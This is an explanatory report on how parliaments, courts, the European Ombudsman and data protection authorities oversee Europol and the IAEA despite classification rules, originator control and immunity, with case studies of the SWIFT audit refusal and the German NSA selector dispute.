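# Scrutiny of international bodies that hold classified or sensitive information

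## What international bodies keep secret and who checks them

Several international organisations hold information that most of their overseers are not allowed to read. Europol, the police agency of the European Union (EU), keeps data on suspects, witnesses and victims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps the findings of its nuclear inspectors. An international project to build advanced AI, if governments ever set one up, would keep test results and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Scrutiny of such a body means that outside parliamentarians, specialist authorities, auditors or judges find out what it does and whether it keeps to its mandate, even though secrecy rules stop them from seeing much of the evidence.

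### Two bodies and what they hold

Europol, based in The Hague, helps national police forces fight terrorism and serious cross-border crime by collecting, analysing and passing on information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Europol Regulation, allows its staff to support national investigations but not to carry out investigative measures themselves or use coercion. Each member state sends data through a national unit, and Europol also receives data from other EU bodies, non-EU states, international organisations, private companies and public sources. Europol (2025) reported a budget of €223.8 million for that year and a workforce of over 1,700 people, with about 300 liaison officers from member states and outside partners. A Management Board of member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive,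 sets the budget and supervises the Executive Director. The agency is likely to grow, because the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 June 2026, would replace the 2016 Regulation and widen Europol's tasks.

The IAEA, in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear technology and runs safeguards, its measures for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors check those declarations on site, and the Agency compares them with samples, open sources and information that governments choose to share. Its files therefore contain both industrial details about power plants and fuel factories and suspicions about particular countries. According to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, a profile by the American non-profit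 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Board of 35 states approves safeguards agreements and oversees safeguards in general, usually at five meetings a year. The Board designates 13 of its members, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. Many governors represent countries that the Agency inspects, including Brazil, Japan and South Korea on the 2023–2024 Board.

### Grades, clearance and need to know

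Classified information is information that an authority has formally marked as harmful to disclose, and rules govern who may see it and how they must store it. The *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) sets the EU's four grades of classification. It was adopted by the Council of the European Union, in which member governments sit. Europol must keep its own rules consistent with that decision.

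| Grade | What disclosure could do to the EU or a member state | Period that first vetting covers | Longest interval between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | Disadvantage its interests | No clearance needed | None |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm its essential interests | Last 5 years | 10 years |
| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Seriously harm its essential interests | Last 5 years | 10 years |
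| TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Do exceptionally grave harm to its essential interests | Last 10 years, or 7 with interviews | 5 years |

A reader normally needs a security clearance to see EU information classified CONFIDENTIEL or higher. A clearance is an official finding, after vetting, that a person may be trusted with information up to a given grade. National authorities, not the EU, vet their own citizens under national law. They check identity, nationality and police records, and for the top grade also finances, schooling and past jobs. Lying on the questionnaire counts against a candidate, and having relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could pressure may too. Some people need no vetting because national law authorises them by virtue of their office. Each state decides which offices qualify, and that can determine whether elected overseers get access.

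Even people with security clearance may see only the information their task requires. This rule, known as need to know, applies at every grade and also between institutions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* (2019) allows the Commission to share CONFIDENTIEL and SECRET material with another EU body only if that body has a need to know and a legal arrangement with the Commission. This complicates scrutiny, because an overseer trying to find out what went wrong often cannot say beforehand which documents it will need, yet it must satisfy the holder of the documents that its request is justified.

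Under the Council's decision, a collection of classified documents may also warrant a higher classification than any single document in it. An overseer looking for a pattern across a thousand files may therefore need a higher clearance than someone who reads them one at a time.

Much of the information Europol handles has no classification grade. Confidentiality duties protect sensitive non-classified information, such as police files or trade secrets, even though it has no formal secrecy mark. The European Union's Europol Regulation requires the agency to write separate rules for this information. The category can be broad. When Europol sent its 2025–2027 work programme to the President of the European Parliament, the covering letter bore the mark "Europol Unclassified-Basic Protection Level" and a warning not to pass it to the public. The Dutch Senate has since put the letter on its website.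 Europol (2025) marked the next programme, for 2026–2028, as public information.

In *Secrecy Inside and Outside*, the EU law scholars Deirdre Curtin and Christina Eckes (2016) connect this ungraded information, which officials share among themselves but keep from the public, with unnecessary secrecy. Institutions use different terms for it. The equivalent category in the European Parliament's rules, as circulated by the Council of the European Union (2013), is "other confidential information". A draft regulation would give all EU bodies the same three levels of non-classified information, which the European Commission lists as public use, normal and sensitive non-classified. In June 2026 the draft was still at first reading, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*. Until it passes, an overseer has to learn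 each body's own rules, and even the highest security clearance does not by itself entitle anyone to an ungraded police file.

### Why an international body is harder to check

When a national parliament oversees the police, one government owns most of the secrets, vets the people who may see them and answers to parliament for the police. At an international body, different states hold these roles.

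The most obvious difficulty is that suppliers can keep control of the information they share. The European Union's Europol Regulation lets states and other official suppliers decide the purposes for which Europol may use their data and restrict who has access to it. Under originator control, the supplier of a classified document also decides whether its holder may pass it on. Europol's director could therefore be willing to show an overseer a file but lack the right to do so.

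An oversight group with members from every EU country depends on 27 vetting authorities, and one state may require a full investigation of a person whom another would authorise by virtue of office. Members' rights to information also differ. The German research institute SWP explains in *Intelligence Support for EU Security Policy* (2018) that national parliamentarians can claim information about national security that members of the European Parliament cannot, because the EU treaties leave national security to the states.

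SWP describes a joint project by the intelligence oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. These bodies found that national law made it largely impossible for them to discuss matters of common interest, most of them highly classified. The intelligence services could exchange secrets across borders, but each overseer could examine only its own country's side of the exchange.

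Immunity also limits outside scrutiny of these bodies. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, which covers Europol and its staff, makes the Union's archives inviolable, so a national court or committee of inquiry cannot simply seize the files. It also shields officials from legal proceedings over their official acts, though Europol staff lose their immunity while they take part in joint investigation teams with national police. The IAEA's statute gives the Agency the immunities it needs for its functions, and members of the public have no court in which to challenge its inspection findings.

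### Good reasons for secrecy, and what it can hide

Much of this secrecy is justified. A police file may identify an informant, who could be killed if it leaked. Nuclear inspectors see plant operators' trade secrets and, in some plants, technical knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. Curtin and Eckes add that a party to negotiations cannot make its strategy public without revealing it to the other side.

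Willingness to share matters most to a body that depends on others for its information. Member states send finished intelligence reports to the EU's analysis centre voluntarily, and SWP assumes that they often hold back the most valuable ones. They would presumably hold back more if they expected leaks, and an overseer with full access to the centre's archive could then find little in it. This is the agencies' best argument against wide disclosure, but it is very hard to test because outsiders cannot count the reports that a service decides not to send.

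The same secrecy rules can hide errors and lawbreaking. *Bruxelles veut faire d'Europol une super police*, an article in the French technology outlet Clubic, relays an investigation which reported that Europol, with its management's knowledge, ran an undeclared computing environment alongside its official databases until an inquiry in 2019. By this second-hand account, people's data was held in a system without the legal safeguards they were owed. The risk to bystanders remains. In August 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which independently supervises how EU bodies process personal data, criticised the proposed new Europol law. The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul* reported that the EDPS feared Europol could keep data on large numbers of people with no established connection to crime, for an unspecified time.

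From outside, a refusal that protects an informant looks exactly like a refusal that protects a manager. Somebody independent has to look behind it.

### Who does the checking

Elected representatives or governments carry out political scrutiny, and they may ask about anything, including whether the body is pursuing the right aims. For Europol, the main forum is the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG), made up of members of the European Parliament and of national parliaments. The legal scholar Wannes Bellaert points out that neither the JPSG nor the European Parliament can formally sanction Europol or its director, except through the Parliament's discharge procedure, a yearly vote on how the agency has carried out its budget. The June 2026 proposal would not change this. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, asks why the two should not at least be able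 to propose the director's dismissal.

Expert supervision is narrower but goes deeper. A specialist authority checks the body against a defined set of rules. For Europol, that authority is the EDPS. SWP calls the EDPS's access to all Europol data, in principle including classified data, a cornerstone of constitutional supervision. But the EDPS's mandate is limited to personal data, so it does not cover whether an operation was wise or worth its cost.

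Audits examine how an agency handles its money. The European Court of Auditors examines Europol's accounts, and Europol's Management Board considered the Court's observations when it gave an opinion on the 2025 accounts. The EU's anti-fraud office can also carry out on-the-spot checks where it suspects fraud in a grant or contract. An agency can pass all these checks and still be keeping data it should have deleted.

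Judicial review lets a court annul an unlawful decision. If Europol refuses someone a document, that person can sue before the EU's Court of Justice or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration and can also open inquiries into the agency. Curtin and Eckes regard judicial review as the most effective restraint on secrecy in EU foreign affairs, provided that somebody brings a case. That condition is a severe limitation for police data, because people cannot sue over data processing they do not know about. According to the Europol Regulation, people usually do not know when a police body collects and processes their data.

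Overseers with broader mandates therefore tend to have less access to information. Parliamentarians may ask about any subject but see little, while the EDPS may see nearly everything but can rule only on data protection. The obvious remedy is for overseers to share their findings, but Europol's arrangements for this are poor. Bellaert notes that Europol's data protection officer and fundamental rights officer, who both work inside the agency, write annual reports that do not go to the JPSG or the European Parliament. Bellaert proposes sending both bodies the reports in confidence, which would take little effort.

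### Five questions for any arrangement

Following one piece of damaging material and asking how far an overseer could get with it is a better way to judge whether scrutiny works than listing committees and legal powers, which is a bad guide. The order of the overseer's steps matters because a failure at an early step can make strong powers at a later one useless.

1. Does the overseer know that the material exists? Curtin and Eckes separate shallow secrets, which outsiders can find out about, from deep ones, where outsiders do not know that they are in the dark. A right to request documents is little use against a deep secret.

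2. Can the overseer see it? Clearance, need to know and the supplier's consent can each block access. A summary that the agency has written about itself counts as partial sight at best.

3. Can the overseer understand it? A parliamentarian alone with a database log, or with the test results of an AI model, may have complete access and learn nothing. Staff, time and technical skill belong in the answer.

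4. Can the overseer report what it found? Someone who reads a secret usually takes on a duty to keep it, and may then be unable to tell colleagues, let alone the public, why they should worry.

5. Can the overseer force a change? Powers run from publishing a criticism to ordering the deletion of data or dismissing a director. Softer pressure is difficult to measure. In June 2020 the IAEA's Board called on Iran to comply with safeguards after it had refused inspectors access to several locations, and by September Iran had agreed to open one of two blocked sites. NTI records both events, but the sequence alone cannot show that the resolution brought about the agreement.

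## Getting documents when a member state controls their release

An overseer who knows that a Europol document exists must often still persuade the state that supplied the information to release it, because originator control lets the supplier restrict access to a document even after sharing it. Intelligence services call the same arrangement between states the third-party rule. The recipient may not show the information to a third party without the supplier's consent.

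### From supply to refusal

Suppose the Spanish police send Europol a file on a smuggling network. Spain decides under its own rules whether to classify the file, at which grade and for how long. Europol can suggest a lower grade but rarely does, because it needs the states to keep sending material, according to *The Future of Europol's Parliamentary Oversight*, a 2014 article by the legal scholar Vigjilenca Abazi that draws on interviews with EU officials. Europol stores the file and uses it in its analysis, but has no right to show it to anyone else.

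A member of the JPSG then asks to read the file. Europol must ask Spain for written consent, which Spain can refuse. Spain need not give a reason and the overseer has nowhere to appeal, as the legal scholar Sofiya Kartalova points out in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information* (2024). Europol may not even ask, because, Kartalova adds, services often worry that a partner will take the request as a sign that something has gone wrong and reconsider the whole relationship.

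Abazi found that citizens' requests under the EU's public access rules depend on the consent of whoever supplied the document, just as overseers' privileged access does. Suppliers once had less control, according to Kartalova, who describes a declaration attached to the Amsterdam Treaty under which a member state could only request that an EU body withhold a document.

### When one report mixes several suppliers' material

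Europol's most useful reports combine information from many countries. If its analysts add Polish phone records and an American tip to the Spanish file, the new report gets the same classification grade as the original material. Abazi calls this derivative classification. The national authorities keep control over the report, so Europol cannot release it even though it wrote it. In 2014, Europol had full discretion only over information from open and private sources, which made up a small part of its holdings.

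Under the European Commission's rules for its own CONFIDENTIEL and SECRET documents, a department that wants to share a document it did not originate needs written consent from the originator, and from the originator of any source material in it. Under such a rule, the smuggling report would need three consents, and one refusal could keep the whole report from the overseer. If the department cannot identify the originator, it exercises originator control itself. A body that loses track of its sources can therefore end up deciding whether outsiders may see the document, which is a good reason to record who supplied each passage from the start.

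National parliaments cannot easily reconstruct such a report from their own countries' files. Abazi notes that they often cannot get information that came from elsewhere, so Spanish parliamentarians might see the Spanish file but not the pattern that emerged when Europol combined it with other countries' files.

### What a right of access is worth

Abazi wrote while the EU was negotiating what became the 2016 Europol Regulation, which was expected to give the European Parliament privileged access to Europol's classified information for the first time. She cautioned that a right of access would bind Europol but have full effect only on the small part of its secrets that Europol controls. Europol also risks losing the states' cooperation if it sides with Parliament against them. One Europol official told Abazi that states which lost trust in the agency could go back to dealing with each other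 through their liaison officers, leaving Europol "out of the picture."

Ten years later, with the Regulation in force, Kartalova found the problem unsolved and argued that EU law forbids it. She accepts that suppliers need to protect their sources and methods. Her target is "absolute" originator control, under which Parliament can see nothing without the supplier's consent. She makes three arguments:

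- The EU's founding treaty tells its institutions to serve the interests of citizens and of member states, without ranking them. An unconditional veto puts the states first every time.
- Some national parliaments may read classified police information under their own law and others may not. Some members of the JPSG therefore know more than others, and citizens do not get the equal attention that the treaty promises them.
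- The veto forces the EU to trust the supplier blindly. Elsewhere EU law allows trust to lapse, for example when a state asked to carry out a European Arrest Warrant finds that the requesting state falls below basic standards.

Kartalova also points to Frontex, the EU's border agency, which handles intelligence under similar parliamentary oversight but without absolute originator control. She gives no figures on whether states share less with Frontex as a result.

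The services' strongest reply is that states can stop sharing. The EU treaties let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Kartalova names one exception, for information from criminal proceedings over terrorist offences. A state may never find out who leaked the information it supplied, so it has strong reason to withhold information if it doubts the overseers.

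Kartalova's constitutional argument does not answer this. It concerns what EU law requires of the Union, and she assumes rather than shows that control can be loosened without a serious loss of security. But the services' argument has a gap too. Abazi cites a 2008 House of Lords report that found that up to 80% of bilateral dealings between liaison officers bypassed Europol. States already had a veto over what Europol released, so the veto was not enough to make them share. Abazi attributes their reluctance partly to fear of leaks and partly to doubts about whether Europol was much use. Still, the figure shows how easily states can take their information elsewhere.

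### The report that the Ombudsman could not read

Under a 2010 agreement, the EU passes financial messaging data to the US Treasury Department, which uses them to trace terrorist funding. The data come from SWIFT, a company based in Belgium that carries messages between banks. As part of this Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme, Europol checks that each American request stays within the agreement's limits. In November 2011 the Joint Supervisory Body, through which national data protection authorities then supervised Europol, audited these checks. It completed its report in March 2012 and gave the European Parliament a non-confidential summary, but not the full text.

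In August 2012, Europol refused to make the report public. A complaint on behalf of a member of the European Parliament reached the European Ombudsman in June 2013, and Emily O'Reilly took over the case when she became Ombudsman that October. She had to read the report to judge whether Europol had applied its rules correctly, and her statute entitled her to do so. She was legally bound to keep it confidential, so the complainant would not have seen it. Europol did not object to her reading it and agreed security arrangements with her staff.

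Europol then had to ask the US for permission. The European Commission had negotiated a secondary document with the US, the "technical modalities", on how to carry out the agreement. It barred Europol from sharing any information from the US Treasury, including types or categories of messages, without the Treasury's written authorisation. The US refused. O'Reilly (2015), in *Presentation by the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly*, told a parliamentary committee that the Americans did not think she had a need to know. They also complained that the supervisory body had written a classified report without their knowledge and then circulated a summary without their permission. A meeting with the US ambassador changed nothing, and O'Reilly closed the inquiry on 2 September 2014. It was the first time in its twenty-year history that the Ombudsman's office had been unable to inspect an EU document.

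Without reading the report, O'Reilly could not say whether Europol was right to keep it secret. The Dutch MEP Sophie in 't Veld told EUobserver that it contained no operational information or intelligence, but O'Reilly could not check this. She instead criticised the technical modalities, which neither the Council nor Parliament had approved, yet which overrode the power of inspection that EU law gave her as Ombudsman. She conceded that the Commission arguably had the authority to agree them, which would make the American veto legally valid.

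The Commission defended the need for the supplier's consent as one of the most important principles of sharing classified information. O'Reilly replied that the principle was about passing information on, whereas she had asked only to inspect it. That distinction is fair, because an inspection reveals the information only to a few more people, who are bound to secrecy, rather than to the public. The American complaint about the summary also deserves some weight, because a supplier that believes a body has already published something without asking will be slow to accept that body's next assurance.

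### The lists that an examiner read for the Bundestag

The second case concerned an elected parliament with much stronger legal powers. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched traffic from an internet hub using search terms from the American National Security Agency (NSA). These "selectors" included phone numbers and email addresses (Associated Press, *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets*, 2016). After press reports that the cooperation had affected EU offices and people protected by German basic rights, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. When the committee asked for the selector lists, the government sought American consent but did not get it, because the US regarded the committee as a third party. In June 2015 the government refused in writing to hand them over.

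As a substitute, the government suggested that an expert read the lists. The committee appointed one and drew up a questionnaire for him. His report described the types of selector and gave the number of selectors the BND had rejected. It also listed the kinds of target, including German embassies, EU institutions and members of European governments and parliaments, but did not name the people or organisations.

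Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court and lost, although the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) accepted much of their argument. It held that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, and that the expert's report had not satisfied that right. It also held that a promise to a foreign state could not by itself limit the right, since treaties rank below the constitution.

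But the constitution also protects the government's ability to conduct foreign and security policy, which depends on cooperation between intelligence services. The court treated the third-party rule as a ban on passing on information that the supplier can lift. The supplier decides who counts as a third party, and the recipient must make all reasonable efforts to obtain consent, which the government had done. The US had announced consequences if Germany handed over the lists, and the court found the government's fear of losing American cooperation reasonable. It also held that the committee had learned a great deal by other means, and that the names of the targets were more of general political interest than essential to the committee's work.

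Both of these last steps are open to doubt. The court reviewed the forecast of harm only to a limited extent because governments have wide discretion in foreign policy, so nobody tested whether the US would have cut back, or for how long. And a committee needs names to find out whether the BND helped to spy on a particular German company. *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (von Achenbach and Nešković, 2016) criticizes the court for diminishing parliament.

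The G 10 Commission, a German body that oversees telecommunications surveillance, had asked for the lists as well. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016) rejected its case on procedural grounds, holding that the Commission could not bring this type of claim, which is reserved for the highest federal bodies and others with constitutional rights of their own. The decision left open whether a small specialist overseer should count as a third party.

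### Ways to limit the veto

Any limit on the veto could lead suppliers to share less, but neither Abazi nor Kartalova measures how much less. The evidence is mainly officials' warnings, American threats and the examples of a few countries where overseers already have wide access.

An overseer that counts as part of the receiving body needs no separate consent to see documents. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) applied this to legal oversight of the BND. It required Germany to design its oversight bodies, and change its agreements with foreign services, so that these bodies no longer count as third parties. Promises already made remain binding. The overseers must be independent, keep strict secrecy and stand outside parliament and its political channels. The separation from parliament explains much of the difference from 2016, when a committee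 of politicians asked for the secrets.

A supplier that distrusts the overseers may send less to the whole body. The court cited the United Kingdom as evidence that cooperation can survive. There, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, has unlimited rights to information. This example is only partly reassuring for Europol because, unlike Britain, it has little intelligence of its own to offer partners in return. The German model would also suit the EDPS or the Ombudsman better than the JPSG, whose members are working politicians.

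A state could consent in advance to scrutiny of the documents it shares, either through a sharing agreement that names the overseers who may inspect whatever it sends or by naming them each time it supplies a file. O'Reilly suggested that future agreements like the finance-tracking one include a specific clause on scrutiny. She also pointed out that the Commission could renegotiate that agreement's technical modalities without reopening the agreement itself. Consent can be narrow. Kartalova reports that some national parliaments allow access only to certain classification grades, or only for selected members.

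If a body seeks advance consent, a state may hold out for an exception or keep its most sensitive files out of the arrangement, but the body learns this during negotiations, before it comes to depend on those files. The American refusal in 2014 suggests that an important supplier might resist an advance-consent clause, but this is weak evidence because the US was reacting to an existing report and a dispute over its summary.

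**Time limits on refusal.** A deadline for answering would stop a member state that supplied a document from blocking a request by ignoring it. Treating silence as consent would be risky, since the supplier could lose control of a secret by missing a letter and would probably regard the disclosure as a breach. Sending unanswered requests to a minister or ambassador is safer. A refusal could also expire after a fixed period. That would do suppliers little harm where an operation is over, but a great deal where a file identifies an informant. Kartalova discusses a related idea, letting the JPSG see sensitive material after the operation has ended, but offers no data on how suppliers would respond.

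German law obliges the government to give a committee of inquiry written reasons for withholding evidence. The government may also have to explain what kind of information it is withholding and why, and it must reconsider if the committee insists. In the selector case, the letter of refusal was too vague on its own, but the Federal Constitutional Court accepted it because the government had shown the committee the relevant agreements and kept it informed about the talks with Washington.

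Giving reasons of this kind should do little to discourage partners from sharing information, because the reasons can describe a secret without revealing it, and neither case records a partner sharing less because of them. Such reasons also help to expose bad refusals. Techdirt's *EU Ombudsman Slaps Down European Commission For Lack Of Transparency* (2014) described a dispute in which the Commission claimed that releasing a letter would harm relations with the UK, although the UK had said it would not. Overseers should therefore ask for the supplier's answer as well as the holder's account of it.

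**Redaction by source.** If only the US refused in the smuggling example, Europol could remove the American passages and show the overseer the rest. This requires analysts to mark the source of each passage as they write. Suppliers keep control of their own material, so they should not share much less as a result. The German government used a version of this method when it concealed or removed passages from the committee's files on the ground that they came from foreign services. No one has measured how partners reacted.

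The drawback is that the missing passages may be the important ones. Suppliers of information may also claim control over text they did not write. The technical modalities covered even types and categories of messages, so the US could object to a summary that a European supervisor had written.

When supplier and overseer disagree, an **independent arbiter** could read the material and decide whether the refusal is justified. If the decision were binding, the supplier would lose final control over release, so this remedy would probably reduce sharing more than any other. The best evidence for this is indirect, namely that the US threatened consequences if Germany released the selector lists against US wishes. An arbiter who could only give an opinion would be less threatening to suppliers. The German examiner shows that an outsider can read a partner's secrets and report on them in general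 terms, and the consequences that the court described concerned handing the lists to the committee. But he answered the committee's questions and did not rule on the refusal, and the government had proposed the arrangement. Supplier and overseer would do better to choose an arbiter together before any dispute arises. The supplier must also agree then to let the arbiter read its material, or it can later shut the arbiter out as the US shut out O'Reilly.

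## Questioning the agency in a joint parliamentary group: Europol

Parliamentarians who cannot obtain a document from Europol can still use the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG) to question the people who run it. Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for the European Parliament to scrutinise Europol together with national parliaments. Article 51 of the Europol Regulation covers the group's composition and powers, and Article 52 covers the European Parliament's access to Europol's information.

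### Members, meetings and powers

The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol (2018) adopted its rules of procedure in Sofia and has revised them since. Each national parliament may send up to four members, or two per chamber if it has two, and the European Parliament may send 16. With 27 member states, the group can have up to 124 members. Members from Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice and police law, may ask questions but have no say in decisions.

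The group normally meets twice a year, first in the country that holds the rotating presidency of the Council and then in Brussels. The presidency country's parliament and the European Parliament chair the group jointly. Meetings are usually public, but the group can meet in private when the subject requires it. A third of the participating parliaments or chambers can force an extraordinary meeting on an urgent matter.

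The chair of Europol's Management Board and the Executive Director, or their deputies, must appear when the group asks. *Parliamentary Scrutiny*, a page on Europol's website, calls this a power to subpoena them. The EDPS must also appear on request, and at least once a year. The group may invite other people, such as Europol's data protection officer. It cannot penalise a witness who appears but gives little information.

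Two members of the group may attend some Management Board meetings as non-voting observers. Only one of them may address the board on the group's behalf, and both must report back in writing.

After a meeting, the group can adopt summary conclusions, which may include non-binding recommendations to Europol. It decides by consensus in principle, so a few reluctant delegations can weaken a criticism, although a parliament that disagrees may annex its own observations. The group seems to have made little use of its power to make recommendations. *Summary conclusions by the Co-Chairs* (Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol, 2019) mostly recounts who spoke and what they said. According to the Dutch parliament's account of the November 2025 meeting, the group's leaders were considering whether to introduce "conclusions". Without agreed recommendations, members have no list to check Europol's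 progress against at the next meeting.

### What Europol must send, and what it may keep

The current Article 51 obliges Europol to send the group certain strategic documents. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) accompany the draft of the new Europol law, and Article 116 of that draft sets out the obligation in detail. The table compares the draft's list of documents with related material it omits.

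| Subject | What the JPSG would receive | What is not on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Crime trends | Strategic analyses, threat assessments, trend reports and situational briefings | Operational details of cases |
| Plans and results | Work programmes, the annual activity report and the Commission's evaluation of Europol | The director's plans for following up audits and EDPS investigations, on which the Management Board gets progress reports |
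| Private companies | Yearly information on personal data exchanged, with anonymised examples | The director's briefings to the board on arrangements with companies and their risks |
| People outside the permitted categories, such as suspects, victims and witnesses | The number of cases in which Europol had to process their data, with durations, outcomes and examples | The underlying records |
| Countries outside the EU | Yearly information on transfers of personal data | The director's briefings to the board on working arrangements with those countries |
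| Research projects | Their number, purposes, safeguards and results | The tools and data themselves |
| Europol's internal watchdogs | Nothing in writing | The annual reports of the data protection officer and the fundamental rights officer |

The group may ask for other documents that it needs, and any delegation can start a request through the co-chairs. But these requests fall under the EU's general law on public access to documents, and Europol describes them as public access requests. A member of the group therefore has much the same legal right of access as a journalist.

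Article 52 gives the European Parliament an explicit right of access to both sensitive non-classified and classified information, subject to agreed procedures and, in practice, to originator control. The group as a whole has no such right to classified information, so its 16 members from the European Parliament cannot freely share classified information they obtain through that institution with the group's national members. Closing the meeting to the public does not change that, because it gives nobody in the room a clearance or a need to know.

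### Following a question to its answer

Members can put written questions to Europol at any time, whether or not the subject is on the agenda. The co-chairs check that each question fits the group's mandate and pass it on. Europol must answer within an "appropriate timeframe", which the rules do not define. Before the September 2019 meeting, the co-chairs set a deadline that gave Europol six weeks to reply. They reported a single written question, from Bilčík, a member of the European Parliament, and Europol answered it before the meeting.

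Members put far more questions orally, but the answers can contain little. The Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2025), the Dutch parliament's report on the group's 17th meeting, describes an example from November 2025. A Commission official had said that national police software must be compatible with Europol's. The Dutch senator Marquart Scholtz recalled that a hack had severely disrupted electronic communication between Dutch prosecutors and courts that summer, and asked about the risk that the link to Europol would also be vulnerable. Jürgen Ebner, then one of Europol's deputy directors, made clear that the agency recognised the risk but did not say what it was doing to reduce it.

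The Dutch report gives no reason for the brevity of Ebner's answer. He may have been unwilling to describe Europol's defences at a meeting anyone could watch online, or short of time. The senator could have used the group's rules to demand a fuller written answer, though Europol's duties of confidentiality would still have applied. If the senator had then asked for the results of a security test, Europol could have assessed the request under the public access law, which allows refusals on grounds of public security. If the results were classified, the group would have had no right to them.

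The senator might have learned more by asking more narrowly whether an outside body had tested the connection, when it did so, and how many serious defects remained unfixed. Europol could have answered these questions without telling hackers where the defects were.

Other exchanges suggest that precise questions work better. At a meeting in Nicosia in early 2026, the Bulgarian MEP Kristian Vigenin asked the Executive Director how Europol could respond to criminals' use of AI. According to *Вигенин*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, she replied that AI was fundamentally changing the agency's work and that police needed new technology and a strategic debate. In November 2026 Vigenin asked Europol's fundamental rights officer, Dirk Allaerts, how he took part in assessing AI tools before the agency introduced them. His answer, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Vigenin*, was more useful.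 He said that Europol consulted him before developing or buying such tools, but conceded that real human oversight was getting harder and that there was still no framework for assessing the tools' effect on fundamental rights. Members can return to that admission at the next meeting.

The group can also learn more, without seeing secret documents itself, when a specialist has already examined the files. In February 2019 the EDPS inspected how Europol checks American requests for bank-messaging data, the same checks covered by the audit that the European Ombudsman was not allowed to read. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then Assistant Supervisor at the EDPS, told the group that September that the inspection had led to eight recommendations, and that Europol verifies the requests but has no access to the data the company then sends to the United States. When members followed this up, he and the chair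 of a board of national data protection authorities said that Europol needed more rights to check the requests effectively.

Members do not always press such points. In November 2025 Ebner told them that Europol had carried out 87% of the EDPS's 237 recommendations, which leaves about 30. The Staten-Generaal report does not mention anyone asking which ones remained or how long they had been outstanding, though it is a summary rather than a transcript.

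### Attendance and continuity

In September 2019, 64 national parliamentarians from 36 parliaments or chambers in 26 member states attended the group's meeting. National parliaments could have sent up to 112 people, four for each of the 28 member states at the time, so they filled somewhat more than half of their places. Nine delegations spoke after the Executive Director's presentation. The meeting summary lists only members of the European Parliament and the German Bundestag as speaking after the data protection session.

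Delegations vary a good deal in size. One Dutch senator attended in November 2025, while the lower house sent only officials. Cyprus sent four members to the November 2026 meeting, according to *Europol*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. These figures come from different countries and meetings, so they cannot show whether attendance is rising or falling. Anyone judging the group should ask for the full attendance lists and count how many members return, because a well-attended meeting of newcomers is little better at following up an evasive answer than a poorly attended one.

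Under the group's rules, parliaments should choose members with relevant expertise and, where possible, keep them in place for their whole parliamentary mandate. The group's structure makes this continuity harder to achieve, because the national co-chair normally changes every six months, as does the parliament that supplies one of the two observers on the Management Board. The secretariat provides some overlap, since it comes from the current, previous and next presidency parliaments and the European Parliament. Poland remained co-chair for an extra six months in 2025 only because Denmark's limited membership prevented it from taking over.

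Europol's side has changed much less. Catherine De Bolle answered members' questions as Executive Director in September 2019 and still did in early 2026. Wiewiórowski, who was head of the EDPS by 2025, spoke at both the 2019 and 2025 meetings. A national parliamentarian attending for the first time questions people who know the earlier answers. A public register of questions, replies and unkept promises would reduce this disadvantage with little effort.

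### Advice on fundamental rights

In 2022, legislators tried to give the group some expertise of its own by adding Article 52a to the Regulation. The article provides for a Consultative Forum that advises the group on fundamental rights when asked. The forum can have up to 11 unpaid members from public bodies, universities and civil society.

Filling the seats took a long time. The group adopted the forum's rules in February 2024 and first called for candidates that June. The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol's *Call for expression of interest from individuals and relevant organisations* (2024) explains that the group postponed the appointments in November in the hope of filling all 11 seats. It planned to decide in Warsaw in February 2025, but the co-chairs still found too few suitable candidates. The group appointed ten members in November 2025, more than three years after Article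 52a became law. The European Parliament's *The 17th meeting of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG) on Europol* calls this the meeting's most notable procedural development. One of the ten, Monica den Boer, is a former Dutch parliamentarian who once sat in the group.

The forum can advise only on subjects that the group, one of its members or Europol's Executive Director asks about. The co-chairs check members' requests and limit their number. The forum must deliver its advice at least four weeks before the group's next meeting, and the group's secretariat publishes it online. Members can then question Europol about the advice in public, which is probably the forum's greatest value.

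The forum's access to information depends on the Europol Regulation and the group's own rules. The forum may therefore help members to understand an AI tool or a data transfer, but it does not give them access to files they could not otherwise see. It is not yet clear whether Europol follows the forum's advice. Vigenin put this question to the forum's chair in November 2026. According to Fakti.bg, the chair replied that practical results required trust, transparency and cooperation.

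### What the 2026 proposal would add to Europol's powers

The Commission's June 2026 proposal, COM(2026) 580, would give the group a much larger agency to watch. According to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026), an official summary, Europol would run a secure cloud and a shared data space where investigators from different countries could work on the same case. It would also open support offices in member states and develop technology for national police forces. The plan includes no additional spending on governance, though it requires about €1.053 billion in additional EU funding, and member states would spend roughly €590 million over the first seven years.

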